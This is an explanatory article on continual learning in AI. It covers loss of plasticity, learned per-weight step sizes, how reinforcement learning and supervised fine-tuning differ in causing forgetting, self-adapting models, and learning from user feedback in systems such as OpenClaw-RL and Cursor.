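In catastrophic forgetting, a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Loss of plasticity is the opposite failure, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new after a long period of training. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) add a temporary problem, the stability gap, in which old abilities drop sharply when the data changes and later recover. They also warn that an agent can look stable merely because it has stopped updating or because it replays everything it ever saw, which takes more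 and more storage.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity. They gave a network thousands of small tasks, one after another, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% on the two-thousandth, roughly what a simple linear model achieves.

Their remedy was continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the usual way to work out how each weight in a network affects the loss. A network begins with random weights, and this variety helps it learn. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that ordinary training gradually reduces the variety. Continual backpropagation restores some of it by replacing a few units that contribute little. A unit's contribution is its activity multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over time. A unit with an activity of 0.5 and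 outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. One with an activity of 2 and a single outgoing weight of 0.01 contributes 0.02, so it is a better candidate for replacement.

The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it has no effect on the output. It starts to have an effect only if ordinary training changes its outgoing weights. Networks with this procedure kept learning through thousands of tasks. But the experiments tested the ability to learn new things, not memory for old ones. A unit that has contributed little recently might hold the network's only information about penguins, and replacing it would erase that information.

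### A step size for every weight

Sutton's main solution to forgetting, which he described to Sequoia Capital, is to give every weight its own step size. Most of these step sizes would be tiny, and the network would learn them. In the bird example, suppose the step size for feathers is a ninth of the one for flippers. The same run of penguins then changes the feathers weight to 0.9 and the flippers weight to −0.9. The prediction for penguins is still correct, and the predicted chance that a sparrow can fly falls only to 90%.

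Nobody could choose billions of step sizes by hand. In 1992 Sutton published IDBD, an algorithm that adjusts each one automatically. It increases a weight's step size when successive corrections keep moving the weight in the same direction, because the steps were too small, and decreases it when the corrections keep reversing, because the steps were too large.

The rain program gives the simplest case. After its first wet day, the estimate rose by 0.08 to 0.28. IDBD remembers that change and, on the next day, multiplies it by the new error. It then multiplies the step size by e raised to the result (here with no further scaling):

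second day wet: 0.1 × e^(0.08 × 0.72) = 0.106,
second day dry: 0.1 × e^(0.08 × −0.28) = 0.098.

While the climate stays steady for a long time, wet and dry days produce errors in opposite directions, and the step size shrinks. If the climate changes, the errors are mostly in the same direction, and the step size grows again. This growth is as important as the shrinking. Javed told Sequoia Capital about people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk at all, but learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. A network that had permanently fixed its oldest knowledge could not relearn in this way.

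So far, the evidence comes from systems far smaller than a modern language model. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) treats step sizes as a way to control what a network keeps and what it forgets, and tests the idea on simple problems. *SwiftTD* (Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton, 2024) combines learned step sizes with temporal-difference learning and predicts more accurately than existing algorithms of that kind.

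At Oak Lab, Sutton and Javed plan to combine learned step sizes with the continual creation of new units, in a large network that learns from a single stream of experience. Sutton said they "hope to do" this "in the next couple years". Javed said that many researchers explored similar ideas between 2016 and 2018, but only for a prepared set of related problems. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab as in its earliest stages and reports that it wants its network to learn without storing or replaying data, which rules out the obvious remedy for forgetting, retraining on old examples. The founders also want a network with a trillion weights to run on 20 watts, which Javed conceded is impossible with current technology. Sutton's statement that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" is therefore a prediction about large models, although a reasonable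 one to test.

### Whether learning from rewards causes less forgetting

Sutton's remedies change how a network learns, but the kind of feedback may also matter. Several recent studies suggest that learning from rewards does less damage than learning from examples.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained some by supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) and others by reinforcement learning (receiving a reward for success). At the same level of performance on the new task, the versions trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of their earlier abilities. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with large losses elsewhere.

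Forgetting depended mostly on how far the model's answers to the new questions had moved from its old ones. The researchers measured this by averaging

ln(old probability / new probability)

over the answers that the old model would have given. Suppose someone asks a model for an even digit. It answers "2" 45% of the time, "8" 5% of the time, and a wrong digit, "7", the other 50%. With a reward for any even digit, it will mostly earn rewards for "2", and might end up with 90% on "2", 9% on "8" and 1% on "7". Training on examples that all say "8" might instead leave it with 1%, 98% and 1%. Both versions are right 99% of the time, but the distance from the original is 1.61 nats for the first and 3.52 for the second.

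A curve based on this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. The researchers then worked out which correct labels would move the image network least. A version trained only to imitate those labels forgot even less than the version trained with rewards. Training on answers from a model that had already learned from rewards did as well as training with rewards directly.

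So a reward seems to protect old knowledge only indirectly. It lets a model improve by choosing among answers it already gives, whereas training on examples may push it toward answers it would hardly ever have given. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models in *Retaining by Doing*. They credited training on the model's own outputs, and ruled out as the cause the extra penalty that developers often add to stop a model moving too far from its starting point. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning learned the new task faster but disrupted more of the model's internal circuits. It also found that how far the model moved did not fully predict how much it forgot.

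Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, object that much of the forgetting blamed on training examples comes from the step size. Researchers usually choose the step size that gives the best score on the new task. In one tool-use experiment, a smaller step size and smaller batches of examples lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on old tasks. In another experiment, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

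They also compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, which uses no reward. In self-distillation, the model writes an answer without seeing the example. A copy of the model that can see the example then assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in that answer, and training moves the original model's probabilities towards the copy's. In effect, the model's weights change to capture what it can learn in context. The next table shows the results, in percentage points, when the researchers chose the settings for both learning and retention.

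| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on old tasks | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Using software tools | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods perform similarly on the first two tasks, but self-distillation is clearly better on the bar exam. It also worked well over a wider range of step sizes. This is useful for a model that has to learn unattended, because each conversation happens only once and nobody can try 21 combinations of settings on it.

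The objection doesn't refute *RL's Razor*, since Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings and compared the best trade-offs for each method. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning mainly with self-distillation, and in much less detail with reinforcement learning. But both studies support using smaller changes, whether these come from rewards, well-chosen labels or just a smaller step size.

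Joshi and colleagues found most of the damage in tasks where the model has to write something, such as code, mathematics or refusals of harmful requests. Scores on multiple-choice questions were less affected, so the model may still have some of the knowledge it seems to have lost but be worse at producing it. Even if it does, a chatbot that no longer refuses harmful requests is a serious problem for a company that updates it while it is in use.

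Replay can also use the model's own outputs. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixes them into later training. One model was trained on a sequence of tasks and scored on how well it retained earlier abilities, with zero meaning no loss. Its score improved from −13.93 to −0.65 when the replayed outputs were equal in amount to 10% of the earlier training data. With 1%, the score was −2.29, a loss 46% smaller than with a well-tuned version that replayed the original examples.

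### The bandwidth argument

If rewards aren't needed to prevent forgetting, Patel's point that a reward carries few bits becomes a strong reason to learn from observations as well. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per episode, when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the reward carries only 0.08 bits on average.

A token to which the model gave a probability of one half also carries one bit. If the model reads 10,000 such tokens in an episode, they carry 10,000 bits. Only tokens from outside the model count, because a model learns nothing about the world from its own guesses. Even so, a web page or an error message usually contains far more information than the verdict at the end of the episode.

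However, most of that information is useless. A random session code of 16 characters, each with 16 equally likely values, carries 64 bits. The message "disk full" might carry only ten bits, but it is more likely to be worth remembering. Something other than the size of the prediction error must therefore determine which information to keep, because ranking by size would put the session code first.

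Prediction can determine some of what is worth learning without any further goal. Learning what a full disk does will help a model predict later messages, but learning the session code will never help it predict anything new. Tandon and colleagues' meta-learning selects what to learn in this way. The designers chose the standard, which is low loss on later text.

But a model also has limited room, so it needs some standard for choosing what to keep. Suppose a travel website shows its adverts in a fixed order and rejects any date with the month first. If learning either pattern would reduce later prediction loss by 50 bits, a learner that only predicts has no reason to prefer one. A customer who wants a flight would rather it learned the date format. The pass-key is a more extreme case, because remembering it hardly improves prediction although it is all the user wants. Low future loss is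 a sufficient standard for learning what is generally predictable, but keeping what matters for a particular purpose requires a goal, whether the user's, the developers' or the learner's.

Patel sees a similar division of labour in animals, with rewards encouraging a separate learning system to extract as much as it can from observation. He had heard from researchers that simply fine-tuning a model on everything it observes works badly. He proposed that a model call for its own fine-tuning, and that rewards teach it to do so usefully.

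*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes its own training material, such as a list of the passage's implications. A program fine-tunes the model on this material, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing the passage again. The model receives a reward when the material leads to better answers, so it gradually learns to write material that improves its answers after training.

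Without any update, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Next-token training on the passage itself raised this to only 33.5%, although it used all of the passage's information. Training on the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%, and to 47.0% after the model had been trained with rewards to write better notes. But SEAL needs somebody to supply questions, which an ordinary conversation doesn't come with. The model also forgot earlier passages as it was trained on new ones.

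### Learning from what users do next

A user's next message often shows whether the last answer was good. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this feedback to train OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can operate software on its user's devices. Their system collects what follows each of the assistant's actions, such as a reply, a tool's output or a change on the screen, and extracts two kinds of signal from it.

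The evaluative signal is a score for the action. A separate language model scores the action +1, 0 or −1 several times, based on what followed it, and the majority score becomes the reward. A passing test counts in the action's favour, and a user having to ask the same question again counts against it.

The directive signal indicates what to change. Suppose the assistant edits a file and the user replies that it should have checked the file first. The separate model turns the reply into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates how likely the assistant would have been to produce each token with the hint. If "check" had a probability of 0.2 without the hint and 0.7 with it, training makes "check" more likely in similar situations without a hint. This is close to self-distillation, with the user's correction in place of an example answer.

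The system can derive a reward from a reply like "thanks, looks good", but not a hint, so evaluative signals are more common than directive ones but contain less information. The system adds the losses from the two kinds of signal. Training runs separately from the assistant, so users don't have to wait for it.

In simulations with users from different professions, the assistant adapted to each user's preferences in about 10.3 sessions, more efficiently than methods that saved memories or written skills without changing the weights. Wang and colleagues also report that their method outperformed training on checkable outcomes alone in tasks that use a command line, a graphical interface, code or other software tools. But simulated users probably have more consistent preferences than real ones. A real user may repeat a question because they were distracted, and the judging model could wrongly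 treat that as a sign of a bad answer.

OpenClaw-RL is a counterexample to the claim that a language model can't get any signal in normal use that it did the wrong thing. The complaint about the noisy hotel would change the model's weights, but the model wouldn't learn to predict the complaint, as it would in next-state prediction. The system uses the user's reply only to judge or correct the action before it, and discards anything else the model might have learned from the reply about hotels or people.

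Cursor, the code editor, has done something simpler with real users. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company explains how it trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion zero. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

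0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor reported that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The company could release a new version and collect data for the next update in about two hours.

An acceptance carries at most one bit of information, but Cursor said that the model handled more than 400 million requests a day, so even this very inefficient signal adds up. The model would still take a long time to learn a single programmer's unusual habit, which is Javed's objection to learning from everybody's data at once.

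### The big world hypothesis and external memory

Sutton and Javed's deeper reason for changing the weights is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that every agent has to rely on approximations. Sutton considers this obvious, because the world contains many other agents. Javed adds that the two largest AI systems could not model each other fully, because each would be as complex as the other. The best an agent can do is keep adjusting its approximations to the part of the world it is in.

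Suppose a program can store only one number, its estimate of the chance of rain, and is used in different towns for a year each. In half of them it rains on 90% of days, and in the others on 10%. The best fixed estimate is 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25. A program that keeps adjusting its estimate will settle near 0.9 or 0.1 in each town and score close to 0.09, so it gains from learning continually even though the climate of each town never changes.

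If the program had room for two numbers and a few days of observations, however, it could store both climates and work out which town it was in. Language models do this in context. The hypothesis therefore matters most where the world contains more kinds of situation than the model could have learned about in advance. Sutton and Javed say it always will. They reject synthetic data as a solution because a simulation is tiny compared with the world. When their interviewer cited self-driving cars that had learned mostly in simulation, Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator against real roads. He would rather have the agent learn and correct its own simulator.

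This is a good argument for continual updating, but it doesn't show that the updates have to go into the weights. Sutton's interviewer suggested that shared skills could stay in the weights while the context holds what is specific to each user. A program can save notes from each conversation and add the relevant ones to the next. The user can read, correct or delete them, and adding a note about penguins doesn't damage an old one about sparrows. In the pass-key test, attention was also much better than updated weights at recalling an exact detail.

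Javed wants the weights to change as well, and notes are a poor way to store some skills. Reading how to balance on a bicycle won't stop a beginner from falling off. A model using full attention also has to search more text as the notes build up, whereas the computation needed to use updated weights doesn't grow with experience. The measurements modestly support Javed's view. Test-time training reduced the loss by 0.018 nats even in a model that could attend to the entire text, and the simulated OpenClaw users got what they wanted sooner with weight updates than with saved memories. Notes currently look safer for storing facts about a person, but the case for changing the weights is stronger for skills that come from practice.

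In late 2026, most deployed systems still keep their weights fixed after training, which Meinert and colleagues, writing in October, describe as common practice. Cursor is an exception, but it makes its updates centrally, in batches, for all its users. Meinert and colleagues list ten properties they want in an agent that learns throughout its life. These include learning during one uninterrupted existence, keeping old abilities while staying able to learn, working within limited storage, and picking up knowledge before any reward makes it useful. Existing methods may achieve some of these separately, but the researchers know of no published test in which a single agent showed them all.
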